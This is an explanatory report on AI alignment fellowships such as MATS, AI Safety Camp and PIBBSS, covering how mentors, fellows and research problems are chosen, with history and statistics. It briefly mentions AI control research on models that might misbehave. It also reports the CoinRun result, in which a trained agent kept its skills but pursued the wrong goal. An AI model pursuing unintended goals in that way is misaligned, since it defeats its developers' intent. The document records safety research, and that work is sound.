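# Mentor-led alignment fellowships and programs that cultivate new research agendas

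## What are the two kinds of program, and where do they differ?

AI alignment researchers study how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what their builders and users intend, including systems that may come to outperform the people supervising them. Most people now enter the field through a fellowship, a funded program in which they do full-time research for several months. Usually a senior researcher picks the fellow and supplies or shapes the project. In a few programs, the organizers instead ask fellows to find their own problem. The choice between these models matters more in alignment than in a field like organic chemistry, because alignment researchers have not agreed on what problem they are trying to solve.

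Many of them call the field pre-paradigmatic. The word goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who described a mature science as having a paradigm, a shared set of problems, methods and examples of good answers that scientists rely on to solve puzzles. Alignment has no problem statement that most of its researchers accept, and no agreed method. *AFFINE: a retrospective* (2026), by the organizers of a month-long theory seminar in the Czech Republic, argues that the field's concepts of mind, cognition and values are too weak to state the core problems, so researchers mostly work on related problems that they can describe in the language of other sciences. That description fits some areas better than others. People who study the internals of present-day language models have fairly settled experimental routines, but they disagree about whether findings on those models will hold for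 much more capable ones.

A research agenda is a connected set of questions, methods and reasons for thinking that the answers would help make AI safe, large enough to occupy several people for years. Anthropic's 2026 call for fellows describes one example, the attempt to trace the internal steps by which a language model arrives at an output. Researchers draw an attribution graph, which is a partial map of those steps, then change the strength of one feature (roughly, an internal pattern that stands for some concept) on the map and watch what happens to the output. They do this because developers who understand how a model works can intervene in it more precisely. A single project within the agenda is much smaller. For example, some of Anthropic's fellows released open-source software for drawing these graphs. A research bet is an idea promising enough to try for some months to see whether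 it can become an agenda.

### Four questions

A mentor-led fellowship admits people to work under a named senior researcher, usually on a project within that researcher's agenda. In an agenda-originating program, the organizers ask participants to find and formulate a research problem or agenda themselves. The two kinds of program differ in who proposes the problem, who selects the participant, who judges progress, and who owns the work afterwards. Ownership here means deciding where the work goes next and getting credit for it from other researchers, rather than holding the copyright.

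The best-known mentor-led fellowship is MATS, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program in Berkeley and London. MATS announced a summer 2026 cohort of 120 fellows (formerly called scholars) and 100 mentors. It groups fellows into streams, each with one mentor or a team of mentors. The main program lasts 10 to 12 weeks, and fellows can then apply for a funded extension phase of 6 to 12 months with less supervision. The Anthropic Fellows program lasts four months and has taken more than 200 people since early 2025. Anthropic researchers mentor the fellows, and projects have to fit the company's research priorities.

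PIBBSS recruits people with research experience in other fields, such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and philosophy, and pairs them with alignment researchers for about three months. It planned for about 20 fellows in its first winter cohort, which began in November 2026. Its parent organization is now called Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt), but the fellowship is still called PIBBSS. Refine was a three-month incubator for independent researchers at the London company Conjecture. Adam Shimi ran it once, in 2022, with five participants. AFFINE held its first seminar, for 30 people, in spring 2026, following a plan its organizers had published as *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026).

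| Program | Who proposes the problem? | Who selects the participant? | Who judges progress? | Who owns the work afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | The mentor, or mentor and fellow together, depending on the stream | Mentors, after a general screening | The mentor; also a research plan midway and a closing symposium | Fellow and mentor jointly, in most streams |
| Anthropic Fellows | Mentors pitch; fellows choose and shape | Anthropic | The mentor, with a public paper as the target | The fellow has the authorship; the agenda is Anthropic's |
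| PIBBSS | Fellow and mentor, during the interviews | Organizers, then mentors | Mentor and organizers | Mostly the fellow |
| Refine | The fellow | The organizer | The organizer, then outside funders | The fellow |
| AFFINE | The participant, often from a list of topics | Organizers | Nobody, as far as research output goes | The participant, if there is any output |

The two kinds are ends of a scale, and none of the five programs is fully at either end. Refine comes closest to the agenda-originating end. Shimi wanted ideas he would not have thought of himself, and the fellows did not have to work on Conjecture's agendas or collaborate with it later. But he chose the fellows and offered those who needed it an introduction to the core ideas of alignment as he understood them.

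Mentor-led fellowships vary a lot in how much say fellows have over their research problem, even within MATS. In one stream, on benchmarks for defensive cybersecurity, the mentors assign the project direction and leave the tactics to the fellow. A mentor in AI control, the study of how to get safe work out of models that might be trying to misbehave, proposes several projects by default but lets fellows pitch others. Abram Demski works on the mathematical and philosophical question of when people can justifiably trust an AI system. He discusses his current research and his fellows' interests with them, and aims to settle on a topic by the second week. His fellows may well have more freedom than a PIBBSS fellow whose mentor arrives with firm ideas.

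PIBBSS has mixed the two models in a single cohort. In 2023 it took 18 fellows and 11 mentors, and a handful of the fellows pursued their own research without a mentor, as Nora Ammann and Dušan Nešić recount in *Retrospective: PIBBSS Fellowship 2023* (2024). The organizers allowed this only when the proposed direction excited them and the fellow had given good evidence of being able to work alone, so someone senior still judged the idea, but at admission. Every fellow, with or without a mentor, also wrote three reports for the organizers, setting out the goal, the plan, how the work might reduce risk and how it might fail.

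A program can also resemble one kind on some of the four questions and the other kind on the rest. In the call for its first cohort, Anthropic said that fellows would not be its employees, that mentors would lead the projects, and that it wanted every fellow to finish with a paper as first or joint first author. Under that arrangement, the fellow gets much of the credit while the mentor keeps much of the control over the project's direction. AFFINE is hard to place on the scale for another reason. Its organizers did not expect novel research within the month. They wanted people who understood the problem well enough to make a serious attempt on it later, so who owns the results hardly matters until a longer fellowship follows.

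### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

MATS also supplied the field's terms for kinds of researcher. In the winter and spring of 2024, its staff interviewed 31 senior researchers, heads of organizations, funders and others. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024) sorts the people the field employs into three archetypes.

A Connector is a strong conceptual thinker who connects theory to current experiments and uses original, high-level ideas to choose among agendas. The examples given are Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris, Evan Hubinger and Alex Turner. Most Connectors can design and run experiments themselves. But they tend to take a long time to produce anything useful, because they first have to absorb many competing models of the problem, and they refine their own by arguing with other researchers.

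An Iterator is a strong empiricist who runs experiments quickly and uses each result to choose the next experiment. Ethan Perez is the central example, and others include Neel Nanda, Chris Olah and Dan Hendrycks. An inexperienced Iterator may take up a question just because someone said it was useful. With experience, Iterators become choosier and can acquire research taste, which is judgment about which questions to pursue, how to test them and when to stop. An Amplifier knows enough to be useful as a researcher but does the most good by managing people and projects or by communicating. Most organizations that recruit and train people for the field depend on Amplifiers, and MATS counts itself among these organizations.

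This sorting is rough. yams and colleagues based it on anonymous interviews, and they warn that few people fit one type and that experienced researchers are especially hard to place. The 2024 definition of "Connector" described how a person thinks, but in an update drawing on 23 further interviews from late 2025, MATS defined Connectors by what they have achieved, as "those who create entirely new research paradigms". Olah was an Iterator in the 2024 sorting, but he is plainly a Connector under the newer definition, because he coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and did as much as anyone to start that agenda. So a program full of Iterators could in principle produce new agendas, and yams and colleagues expect that Iterators with enough experience will often do well in roles designed for Connectors.

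Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, linked the archetypes to program design in *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024), a public note on his $25,000 grant to the organization. He wrote that MATS selects people to suit established mentors' preferences, not for their original ideas, and that its training emphasizes scientific and engineering skills more than generating ideas or spotting gaps. He also thought a Connector ideally needed 12 to 24 months, while MATS then offered ten weeks with an optional four-month extension. For these reasons, he was not surprised that most MATS scholars were Iterators, and he wanted a program like PIBBSS to exist alongside MATS.

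Part of that contrast has since disappeared, because a MATS fellow who gets the longest extension can now stay for about 15 months, which is within Kidd's range. The application process seems much the same, as MATS still compares applying to its streams with applying to PhD supervisors. If Kidd was right about the causes, the extra time alone will probably not turn many fellows into Connectors.

### Organizations, teams and agendas

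When people argue about what these programs achieve, they often conflate three things alumni might go on to do: starting an organization, leading a team, and creating a new research agenda.

Starting an organization doesn't require a new research agenda. Kidd argued for more founders in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), and in the discussion below it he listed the organizations whose founders he regards as the central successes. The list includes research groups such as Redwood and METR, but also BlueDot, which runs courses, Constellation, which runs a shared office, and MATS. A new company that applies established tests to new models would also be working on an old agenda.

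Leading a team can require even fewer new ideas. In a comment on the report by yams and colleagues, a member of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that the team's most important vacancy in April 2024 was for managers, and that it wanted people enthusiastic about its existing agenda. A co-author of the report replied that people managers and research leads are separate roles at Google DeepMind. A research lead chooses a research direction and guides others in it, but that direction may still fall within somebody else's agenda.

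A new line of research also doesn't require a new organization. Gabriel Weil, an assistant professor of law, used his 2023 PIBBSS fellowship to work out how tort law could make AI developers bear the cost of the catastrophic risks they create. Kidd counts this among the novel approaches that PIBBSS helped create, and an academic can pursue it from a law school. It is a full research agenda only if other people take it up and keep working on it, which is one reason new agendas are much harder to count than new companies.

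The three outcomes often coincide, which is presumably why people merge them. For example, yams and colleagues found that most small safety labs formed around one Connector who wanted a team to help pursue his or her ideas. AFFINE, despite its emphasis on theory, listed people able to start sensible organizations among its goals. But the number of organizations that alumni have founded is weak evidence about new agendas. It is also weak evidence about the fellowship unless one has some idea of what would have happened without the program, because some of those founders would have founded something anyway.

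Critics of mentor-led fellowships say the programs produce people who extend existing agendas. AFFINE's organizers argue that in an unsettled field, the only predictable way to produce presentable results within months is to accept somebody's frame too early. Defenders reply that existing agendas have far more experiments waiting than people to run them. A co-author of the 2024 talent report argued that the field's immaturity calls for more "dry scientific churning", because even ordinary researchers can make first-rate contributions at such a stage.

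## How did mentor-led fellowships become the usual way into alignment research?

Who usually chose a newcomer's research problem changed twice between 2015 and 2022. At first the host organization chose it, then newcomers chose their own for several years, and from late 2021 individual senior researchers made most of the choices.

### MIRI's open problems

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published a technical agenda around the start of 2015 and looked for mathematicians and programmers to work on it. It grew from three researchers to six that year, according to Malo Bourgon's *2015 in review* (2016). One of the agenda's open problems was logical uncertainty, or how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that no one has yet proved or disproved. For example, someone who has looked at enough digits of π should come to expect that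 3 and 8 occur equally often, even without a proof. A good mathematician could start on such a problem without years of background in AI, which presumably made it suitable for a workshop.

In the summer of 2015, MIRI hosted six workshops and sponsored the three-week MIRI Summer Fellows Program. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, ran the program in July. CFAR had arranged it at short notice, on the condition that at least 14 good participants signed up. Bourgon credits the workshops and the fellows program together with leading to job offers for two attendees, Mihály Bárász and Scott Garrabrant. At the first workshop, Garrabrant had proposed a conjecture about how to reason about what would follow if a computation had given a different answer. Sam Eisenstat later disproved both the conjecture and a revised version of it, but MIRI still hired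 Garrabrant in December. So participants could bring their own ideas to problems that MIRI had already picked.

MIRI's 2016 summer program lasted 16 days and had 14 attendees, ranging from undergraduates to assistant professors. According to the *2016 summer program recap*, they spent four days on a CFAR retreat, two on a course in MIRI's agenda, three on joint research, and three on other activities such as forecasting practice and conversations with MIRI staff. This left little time to find a new problem, and MIRI did not expect anyone to. It wanted to teach mathematical intuitions and problem-solving. It had also found the programs useful for recruiting, with the 2015 fellows program alone supplying one full-time and two part-time researchers.

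CFAR and MIRI kept running the summer programs, in some years under the name AI Summer Fellows Program. The fifth ran from August 9 to 24, 2019, in Bodega Bay, California. By then the organizers also hoped to produce thinkers "who can locate a good question" (*MIRI Summer Fellows Program*, 2019). But they still taught MIRI's perspective on AI safety and aimed the program at people interested in embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Any good questions the fellows found were therefore likely to fall within MIRI's view of the field.

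### AI Safety Camp

In late 2017, Linda Linsefors, who has a PhD in theoretical physics, was looking for people to do alignment research with. At a conference in London that November, she came up with a plan to rent a venue and invite others in the same position. The plan became AI Safety Camp. Volunteers ran it, and participants could propose the research topics.

The founders tried to run the camp with very little help from experts. Their founding proposal, *AI Safety Research Camp* (2018), asked advisers for one or two sessions of several hours to improve the project plans, and about the same amount of time to comment on draft papers. The first camp took place in Gran Canaria from April 12 to 22, 2018, with about 20 participants, and cost €11,572. The participants had suggested topics in advance, formed five teams around the most popular ones, and prepared online for about six weeks. A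 month after the camp, Linsefors and a co-organizer reported in *The first AI Safety Camp & onwards* (2018) that Paul Christiano had funded one team to continue its work on bounded rationality, that another team was writing a paper, and that at least two participants had changed their career plans towards AI safety.

Letting newcomers choose did not necessarily lead them to start new agendas, as the founders had predicted. Projects had to show progress quickly, stay close to current work, and be easy to split among several people. The founders acknowledged in their founding proposal that these conditions favor extending earlier work over finding completely new approaches. They hoped the people they trained would take bigger risks later.

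The plan for advisers worked less well. Many senior researchers were slow to answer, so if the organizers waited until the teams had settled on topics, the replies might come too late, but writing earlier risked asking people who knew little about the topics chosen. A related program in 2019 dealt with this by bringing the experts to the participants. *AISRP 2019* reports that 44 applicants each wrote a research proposal, and the 20 who were accepted spent five days near Oxford discussing their ideas, with feedback from ten senior researchers, before forming six teams. The 20 participants got a lot of senior attention, although some of the ten researchers visited only briefly.

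AI Safety Camp itself changed how it chose projects several times.

| Edition | Dates and place | Participants | Who proposed the projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2018, Gran Canaria | about 20 | Participants |
| 2 | October 2018, near Prague | 27 | Participants |
| 3 | April–May 2019, Madrid | 28 | Participants |
| 4 | May 2020, online | 24 | Participants |
| 5 | January–May 2021, online | 22 | Participants |
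| 6 | January–June 2022, online | 45 | Mentors |
| 7 | October 2022, near Prague | 11 | Experienced researchers, who invited others |
| 8 | March–June 2023, online | 65, plus 14 research leads | Research leads |
| 9 | January–April 2024, online | 122, plus 24 research leads | Research leads |
| 10 | January–April 2025, online | 156, plus 31 research leads | Research leads |

The fifth camp produced probably the best-known result from the years when teams chose their own problems. Jack Koch, James Le and Jacob Pfau, working with Lauro Langosco, used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player has to collect a coin, normally at the end of the level. When they put the coin in random places, the trained agent ignored it and still ran to the end. It had kept its skills but was pursuing the wrong goal. *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp* (2021) records that the team published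 a paper, which was accepted by a workshop at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Theorists had already worried about this kind of failure, and the team demonstrated it in working systems. So newcomers without a supervisor could pick a problem that other researchers valued, and the one they picked extended existing work.

Most teams had less success, or at least less visible success. Charlie Steiner, in *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* (2022), interviewed a sample of participants and mentors and came away thinking that the camp mainly helped people find out whether they were suited to research and show their abilities to employers. Participants often learned more about themselves than about AI. They got surprisingly little from their mentors, most of whom put in few hours and acted as occasional advisers and proofreaders.

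For the sixth camp, in 2022, the organizers let mentors choose the problems. The mentors included John Wentworth, Beth Barnes, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Kokotajlo. In the call for applicants, *Applications for AI Safety Camp 2022 Now Open!* (2021), Adam Shimi, one of the organizers, recommended the camp to people who did not yet feel they had enough research taste to choose their own problems. Within a year he was running Refine, partly as a reaction to programs built on existing agendas. Applications to the camp rose from 39 to 229, but interest in AI safety was growing anyway, and the mentors' names may have attracted more applicants than the new format did.

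The change had mixed results. On the camp's feedback forms, the average rating for mentors and feedback rose from 3.58 out of 5 in 2021 to 4.11 in 2022, while overall satisfaction with the camp stayed at 4.16. Only 19 people filled in the form each year, fewer than half of the participants in 2022. Remmelt Ellen, the camp's coordinator, wrote in a reply to Steiner that about three mentors were a little negative about the experience and three others were somewhat to very positive. Half or more of the teams had also explored angles their mentors had not planned.

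Since 2023 AI Safety Camp has had research leads, now called project leads, who propose a project and then pick a team for it. *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp* (2025) treats anyone at least a year into a PhD as qualified to lead, along with anyone who has completed a program such as PIBBSS or MATS. The organizers help improve each plan and do not require an original idea. So people near the start of their careers still choose problems at the camp, but only about one participant in six does.

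### The external assessment

The organizers of AI Safety Camp commissioned an assessment of it from Arb Research, a consultancy. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) tried to estimate how many participants became AI safety researchers but would not have joined the field without the camp. They used a survey that 24 of 249 past participants answered, and the publication records of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps.

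Of those 101 people, 21 first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting their camp project or its follow-ups. Holton and Yagudin then removed anyone with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, which left 8 people, or 7.9%. In the survey, four respondents said the camp had been pivotal in getting them into alignment research, and eight said it had nudged them along a path they were already on. If the camp was pivotal for none of the people who didn't respond, it was pivotal for only 1.6% of all participants. Holton and Yagudin settled on an estimate of 5–10%, with 70% confidence.

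They estimated that each new researcher would cost roughly $12,000 to $30,000, assuming that a camp for 100 people costs between $60,000 and $300,000. Combining the higher camp cost with the lower conversion rate would raise that to $60,000. For comparison, they estimated that the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individuals, was paying about $53,000 for a year of training in AI safety.

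These numbers are uncertain because the central estimate depends on only eight people, and Holton and Yagudin had no comparison group of similar applicants who did not attend, some of whom would surely have published too. Arb's directors were alumni of the camp and the organizers commented on a draft, although Holton, who led the work, had no such connection. Holton expected to find almost no real career changes and was surprised to find several, which is mildly reassuring. We also cannot tell from the assessment whether newcomers do better with their own problems or with a mentor's, because it combines two camps where teams chose the topic with one where mentors did, and Holton and Yagudin did not try to measure the quality of the research.

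### The first MATS cohorts

MATS began in late 2021 with a single mentor, Evan Hubinger. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a university group concerned with threats to humanity's survival, organized it as SERI MATS. Hubinger had himself been an intern at MIRI. Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI, 2018) lists him among the MIRI interns at a workshop in August 2018, alongside Linsefors.

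The organizers asked discussion leaders on an introductory AI safety course to recommend promising participants, whom they then interviewed. Those accepted did a paid six-week trial at ten hours a week. They worked through Hubinger's reading list, and each wrote a post explaining and expanding on a piece of existing research from a set he had selected. Hubinger read the posts, of which the organizers expected 10 to 15, and decided who could continue. The successful scholars would then spend two months on a problem from his list of subproblems. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, recommended $195,000 for this first program.

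The organizers announced six mentors for the summer of 2022: Hubinger, Wentworth, Barnes, Armstrong, Alex Gray and Leo Gao. They planned four weeks of part-time reading and discussion about an agenda, a two-week research sprint to see whether mentor and scholar suited each other, and eight weeks of full-time research in Berkeley. Scholars would receive $6,000 for the first two stages and $16,000 for the last. MATS's *Summer 2022* reports that the program ended up with 31 fellows and 7 mentors, and that the online part lasted five weeks instead of the planned six.

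The organizers built the program around mentors, whose time they called their "limiting constraint" in *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*. They would therefore rather turn away a strong applicant than admit a weak one, and they let mentors shape the program and leave at any time. Each mentor set questions for applicants. The organizers believed that working one-to-one with a mentor was the quickest way to learn to do alignment theory, and that scholars could give back some of the mentor's time by acting as research assistants. For the first few months, they preferred scholars to work on the mentor's agenda.

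The MATS organizers called alignment pre-paradigmatic and wanted to support many different agendas, so that the field would not depend on any one of them. They also hoped that scholars would later pursue original agendas and mentor others. Like AI Safety Camp's founders, they expected newcomers to practice on something more manageable before doing original work.

### Why the mentor-led model spread

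AI Safety Camp and MATS both had to work around a shortage of experts. The camp asked experts for a few hours' help with somebody else's project, while MATS asked for much more time but let them spend it on their own research, with help from people they had chosen. Mentoring at MATS takes less extra time than it appears to, since a busy researcher would have spent some of that time on the research anyway. The arrangement therefore gives mentors a reason to take part, which the camp had struggled to find.

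It probably also improves the feedback. A mentor who has thought about a problem for years can quickly tell a newcomer that an approach has already failed, and will notice when a small result matters. The higher ratings for mentors at the 2022 camp fit this explanation, but they are weak evidence.

Funders liked the model. Open Philanthropy's grants rose from $195,000 for the first MATS cohort to $1,008,127 for the second and $1,538,000 for the third. The second grant came to more than $32,000 per fellow, whereas the 2021 AI Safety Camp, which was online and part-time, had cost under $500 per participant. The ARM Fund's grant note *Viktor Warlop, Oliver Zhang*, named after the two organizers it supported, cites their experience and then lists mentors with their employers, including Ethan Perez at Anthropic and Neel Nanda at DeepMind. The mentors' reputations may have decided the funding,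 since a funder who cannot assess 31 unknown researchers can still form a view of seven well-known ones, but this is an inference that neither funder states.

AI Safety Camp had no such list of names to offer once junior research leads were choosing the projects. Its organizers ran the ninth edition, in early 2024, without funding, and were appealing for another $21,000 to hold even a minimal version of the next one. The variety of projects may also have made the camp harder to fund. By then they ranged from the theory of agents to copyright litigation, and a funder enthusiastic about one might have had no interest in the other.

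Mentors may also help newcomers produce work that outsiders can judge, since a project within a known agenda comes with accepted methods and an audience that can evaluate it. In its note, the ARM Fund cites alumni papers at top conferences, jobs on safety teams at AI companies, and new nonprofits. But AI Safety Camp aimed for publishable papers from the start, and the CoinRun team wrote one on a topic it had chosen itself. The demand for visible output better explains why short programs favor manageable problems than why mentors should choose them.

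The model also needed enough mentors, and in 2015 there were hardly any. *SERI MATS Program Winter 2022 Cohort* lists 17 for the winter of 2022–23. Among them, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares, Vanessa Kosoy and Armstrong had worked for or with MIRI in 2015. Alex Turner, like Hubinger, had been an intern at the 2018 workshop in Berkeley. Mentor-led fellowships grew partly because earlier newcomers had become senior enough to take on fellows of their own.

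### Growth since 2022

By January 2026, MATS had trained 446 fellows with more than 100 mentors. In 2026 it moved to three cohorts a year, adding its first autumn program, which ran from September 28 to December 4. The next cohort starts in January 2027.

AI Safety Camp had trained nearly as many people as MATS. Its organizers estimated that about 400 people had completed a camp by the spring of 2025. Most of them had worked part-time and from home, while MATS fellows generally had a stipend, an office and several months of full-time research. In 2021, the organizers of MATS wanted people to reason about alignment from first principles instead of running experiments. Theory is now one of seven tracks, which also include empirical research, policy, security and biosecurity.

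## How does a mentor-led fellowship decide who works on what?

MATS staff first choose the mentors and divide the places in the cohort among them. Each mentor then picks fellows, and mentor and fellow settle on a project last. The choice of mentors therefore limits what anyone in the cohort can work on.

The winter 2023–24 cohort is a good one to follow through these steps because *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) gives the MATS staff's criteria and many of the results. The cohort had 63 fellows, most of whom spent at least part of the ten-week program in Berkeley.

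### Choosing the mentors

MATS starts from mentors mainly because it believes they are the best judges of who can contribute to their research projects. That is hard to dispute for projects mentors already have in mind, but a mentor may be no better than anyone else at spotting a person whose best work would be on something the mentor has never considered.

MATS can support only as many fellows as its funding allows, and Rocket and colleagues acknowledge that this funding depends somewhat on how enthusiastic funders are about a given cohort's mentors. So well-known mentors probably help MATS raise money, as the early grants suggested.

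Choosing mentors is harder than ranking them, because each mentor's value depends on who else is in the cohort. Suppose two agendas each have a 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 19% if they succeed or fail independently, but it stays at 10% if both depend entirely on the same assumption and so succeed or fail together. MATS therefore wants a "diverse portfolio of research bets".

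It does not try to solve this problem in full. MATS plans one cohort at a time and rarely saves money for later ones. Its executive team assesses prospective mentors mainly by asking six questions:

1. How much would a little more work on this agenda reduce catastrophic risk from AI?
2. What do experts whom MATS trusts think of the person and the agenda?
3. How much "exploration value" would there be in supporting the agenda, and could it start a paradigm shift if the field needed one?
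4. How experienced is the person at research and at mentoring?
5. What would the person do with the time if MATS said no?
6. How would supporting this person and their fellows affect which ideas and people the wider field develops?

The question about exploration value most clearly favors original agendas. It allows MATS to take on someone whose agenda will probably fail but would matter a lot if the popular ones failed first. Some of the other questions put such people at a disadvantage, because researchers with new agendas tend to have fewer expert admirers and less experience. Rocket and colleagues do not explain how much weight each question gets.

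MATS also considers the field as a whole when it chooses mentors. It may turn down a good mentor who already gets enough students through a university. It worries about steering the field by accident, since a cohort of about 60 was large compared with the roughly 500 technical researchers then working on AI safety.

MATS had 23 named mentors that winter, seven returning and 16 new, and they represented ten agendas. The retrospective opens by giving the number of mentors as 20. MATS does not explain the difference, but the lower figure probably counts each team as one mentor. Four of the 23 belonged to a group at New York University, which the call for applicants, *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24* (2023), lists as one team.

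### Dividing the places

MATS could not afford as many fellows as its mentors wanted. The executive team allocated places by estimating how valuable one more fellow would be to each mentor, up to the mentor's chosen maximum. An experienced mentor might get four fellows before a less experienced one got any, but a new mentor's first fellow might be worth more than an experienced mentor's eighth. After surveying alumni, MATS and its partner also cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, which let them fund about 18 more fellows, over a quarter of the cohort.

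Mentors' time was scarce too. In a survey, 95% of them said that supervising another fellow would have taken time away from their own projects, and 20% said it would have left less time for their other fellows. This may be why even a mentor who likes new ideas might prefer a fellow who fits the existing agenda, since a fellow with an unrelated idea takes just as many hours but contributes less to the mentor's own work.

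However, many more mentors expected MATS to advance their particular agendas than later reported that it had. Rocket and colleagues attribute this to first-time mentors expecting too much from a ten-week program.

### Picking the fellows

MATS received 429 applications for that winter's program and accepted 15% of applicants. Each candidate applied to work under a particular mentor, who reviewed the application. Acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33% across mentors. A low rate could mean that a mentor was strict or just had many applicants.

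Most mentors set applicants demanding questions or tasks. David Dalrymple asked them for their favorite definition of a stochastic hybrid system (a mathematical model that combines continuous change with sudden jumps and randomness) and why they chose it. Jessica Rumbelow asked what they could learn about a model's training data from its outputs alone. Neel Nanda asked them to spend about ten hours on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability (the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behavior) and show their progress.

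Nanda then took 30 people into an online training phase, which ended with a two-week research sprint in pairs. He chose ten, mainly on how they did in the sprint. The successful pairs kept working on their sprint projects during the main program. Nanda's stream still works roughly this way, with about 32 people invited to the online phase for summer 2026 and about eight places in the main program.

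MATS also bought programming tests from the company CodeSignal, but had only enough for 20–32% of each mentor's applicants. Of the fellows it accepted, 40% had a perfect score, compared with 15% of applicants. Mentors could ignore the results. One mentor rejected two applicants with perfect or nearly perfect scores, one of each. In a later survey, that mentor wished the applicants had had more programming experience.

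Rocket and colleagues defend this strictness by arguing that a few exceptional fellows probably account for most of the program's impact, and that MATS has too little money and mentor time to accept every good applicant. They also repeat MATS's old rule that it would rather reject a strong applicant than admit a weak one. This rule is hard to reconcile with the first argument, because if most of the impact comes from a few people, wrongly rejecting one of them is a very serious mistake. Applicants with unusual ideas are also presumably the easiest to misjudge with questions written for somebody else's agenda.

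A fellowship is most likely to lose originality when it decides who works on what. MATS can choose an original mentor, but that mentor then looks for people to help with a particular agenda. One winter, MATS had ten agendas, and an applicant with a promising idea outside them had nobody obvious to send it to. Some mentors choose differently. One recently looked for fellows who seemed happy to spend the whole program thinking, without feeling they had to produce something others could easily judge.

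MATS has since taken over part of the screening. *Apply to MATS 8.0* (2025) describes a process in which, by summer 2025, candidates filled in a general application before applying to mentors, who still reviewed them independently. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS screened candidates with essay questions and a 20-minute reasoning test. Empirical-track candidates who passed then took central tests of research taste and technical skill before they could apply to streams. Mentors ranked the applicants they wanted, and MATS made offers using both their rankings and the applicants' own.

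*My MATS 11.0 Application Experience* (2026), written by a fellow accepted into the autumn 2026 cohort, describes the taste test. Applicants read about a fictional scenario involving AI, came up with hypotheses, and decided which follow-ups to pursue first. The fellow also spent 20 to 25 hours answering 14 questions for nine streams. The questions most often asked about a research direction that interested the applicant. Eight streams rejected the application, and OpenAI's safety team accepted it. The fellow advises against choosing fashionable topics or proposing a follow-up that a paper already suggests.

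Choosing fellows to fit a mentor's needs still leaves some room for originality, and a mentor may well prefer an applicant with fresh ideas. But the ideas have to interest that mentor, which favors applicants who propose new experiments within the mentor's agenda over those who argue for abandoning it. In its general advice to applicants, MATS says that mentors look for evidence that a candidate can learn quickly, do strong research and produce meaningful results.

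### The interpretability problem

At the two-day closing symposium, 52% of the fellows' presentations featured some form of interpretability, and these talks took up the whole first day. Mechanistic interpretability alone featured in 37% of presentations. In the discussion below the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Ryan Kidd put interpretability at 44% of the fellows' research. That is lower than 52%, probably because a talk can feature interpretability without the project being mainly about it.

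MATS itself thought the share was too high, even though it had chosen the mentors with diversity in mind. The way places were divided among mentors probably contributed. Nanda had ten fellows, about a sixth of the total, and pointed out in the same discussion that the number of fellows is a better measure of the research mix than the number of mentors.

A commenter who works in AI policy argued that MATS had partly shaped its fellows' interests by selecting both the fellows and their mentors. MATS staff replied that they had tried to recruit governance mentors, but only one of the seven people they approached for summer 2023 was interested. Both sides have a point, since MATS cannot appoint mentors who don't want the job but does decide how many fellows the willing ones get.

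For summer 2024, Kidd planned to cut interpretability to 35% of fellows' research and raise oversight and control from 17% to 27%. Oversight here means supervising models that may be more capable than their supervisors. Interpretability was still the most popular area among applicants and potential mentors, but MATS could plan to reduce its share because the mix of research depends more on how MATS allocates places than on what applicants prefer.

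In *MATS mentor selection* (2025), Daniel Filan and Ryan Kidd explain how MATS also changed the way it chose mentors. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for a total of 223 fellows, while MATS expected a cohort of 80. Twelve outside advisers rated the applicants from 1 to 10, mostly within their own areas of expertise. MATS generally accepted anyone with an average of 7 or more. It also took some people rated between 5 and 7 to make the research more diverse, partly because it suspected that its advisers had biases. Filan and Kidd call this a "chain of trust", in which MATS picks advisers, advisers pick mentors, mentors pick fellows, and fellows often pick the specific project.

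| Track, winter 2024–25 | Share of mentor applicants | Share of accepted mentors | Share of fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 21% | 29% | 31% |
| Evaluations | 16% | 21% | 22% |
| Interpretability | 28% | 18% | 23% |
| Governance and strategy | 17% | 16% | 10% |
| Agency (theory of ideal agents and how they interact) | 17% | 16% | 13% |

The new process reduced interpretability's share. MATS accepted 7 of the 24 mentors who applied in that area, compared with 11 of the 18 in oversight and control. The interpretability mentors it accepted then got more fellows each than mentors in any other track, so their share of fellows was higher than their share of mentors.

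A program can spread fellows across established fields without finding new ones, and averaging advisers' ratings may put a new agenda at a disadvantage. If one adviser gives it 9 and two others give it 3, it averages 5 and only just qualifies for consideration, while an agenda that all three find fairly good gets in automatically. MATS tried to compensate by paying special attention to specialists when judging neglected areas. But only one of the 12 advisers worked on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason, while six worked on control and related testing.

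The advisers were also part of the existing field. After critics commenting on the post asked who they were, MATS named ten of them, including Nanda, Ethan Perez and Lee Sharkey, who had all mentored for MATS. Advisers had to declare conflicts of interest, and MATS ignored any rating a person gave themselves. It also made an exception to its timetable for one late applicant who was very prominent in the field. Relying on such advisers makes sense for an organization whose staff cannot be experts in every area, but it means that a new mentor usually needs the approval of established researchers.

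Admission to MATS has become much more competitive for both fellows and mentors. MATS accepted 33% of fellowship applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% of those who finished the application. The acceptance rate for mentors fell from 100% in summer 2022 to about 44% in winter 2024–25 and 27% for winter 2026. A commenter on *MATS mentor selection* counted 55 mentors for summer 2025, just under half of the 115 who had applied.

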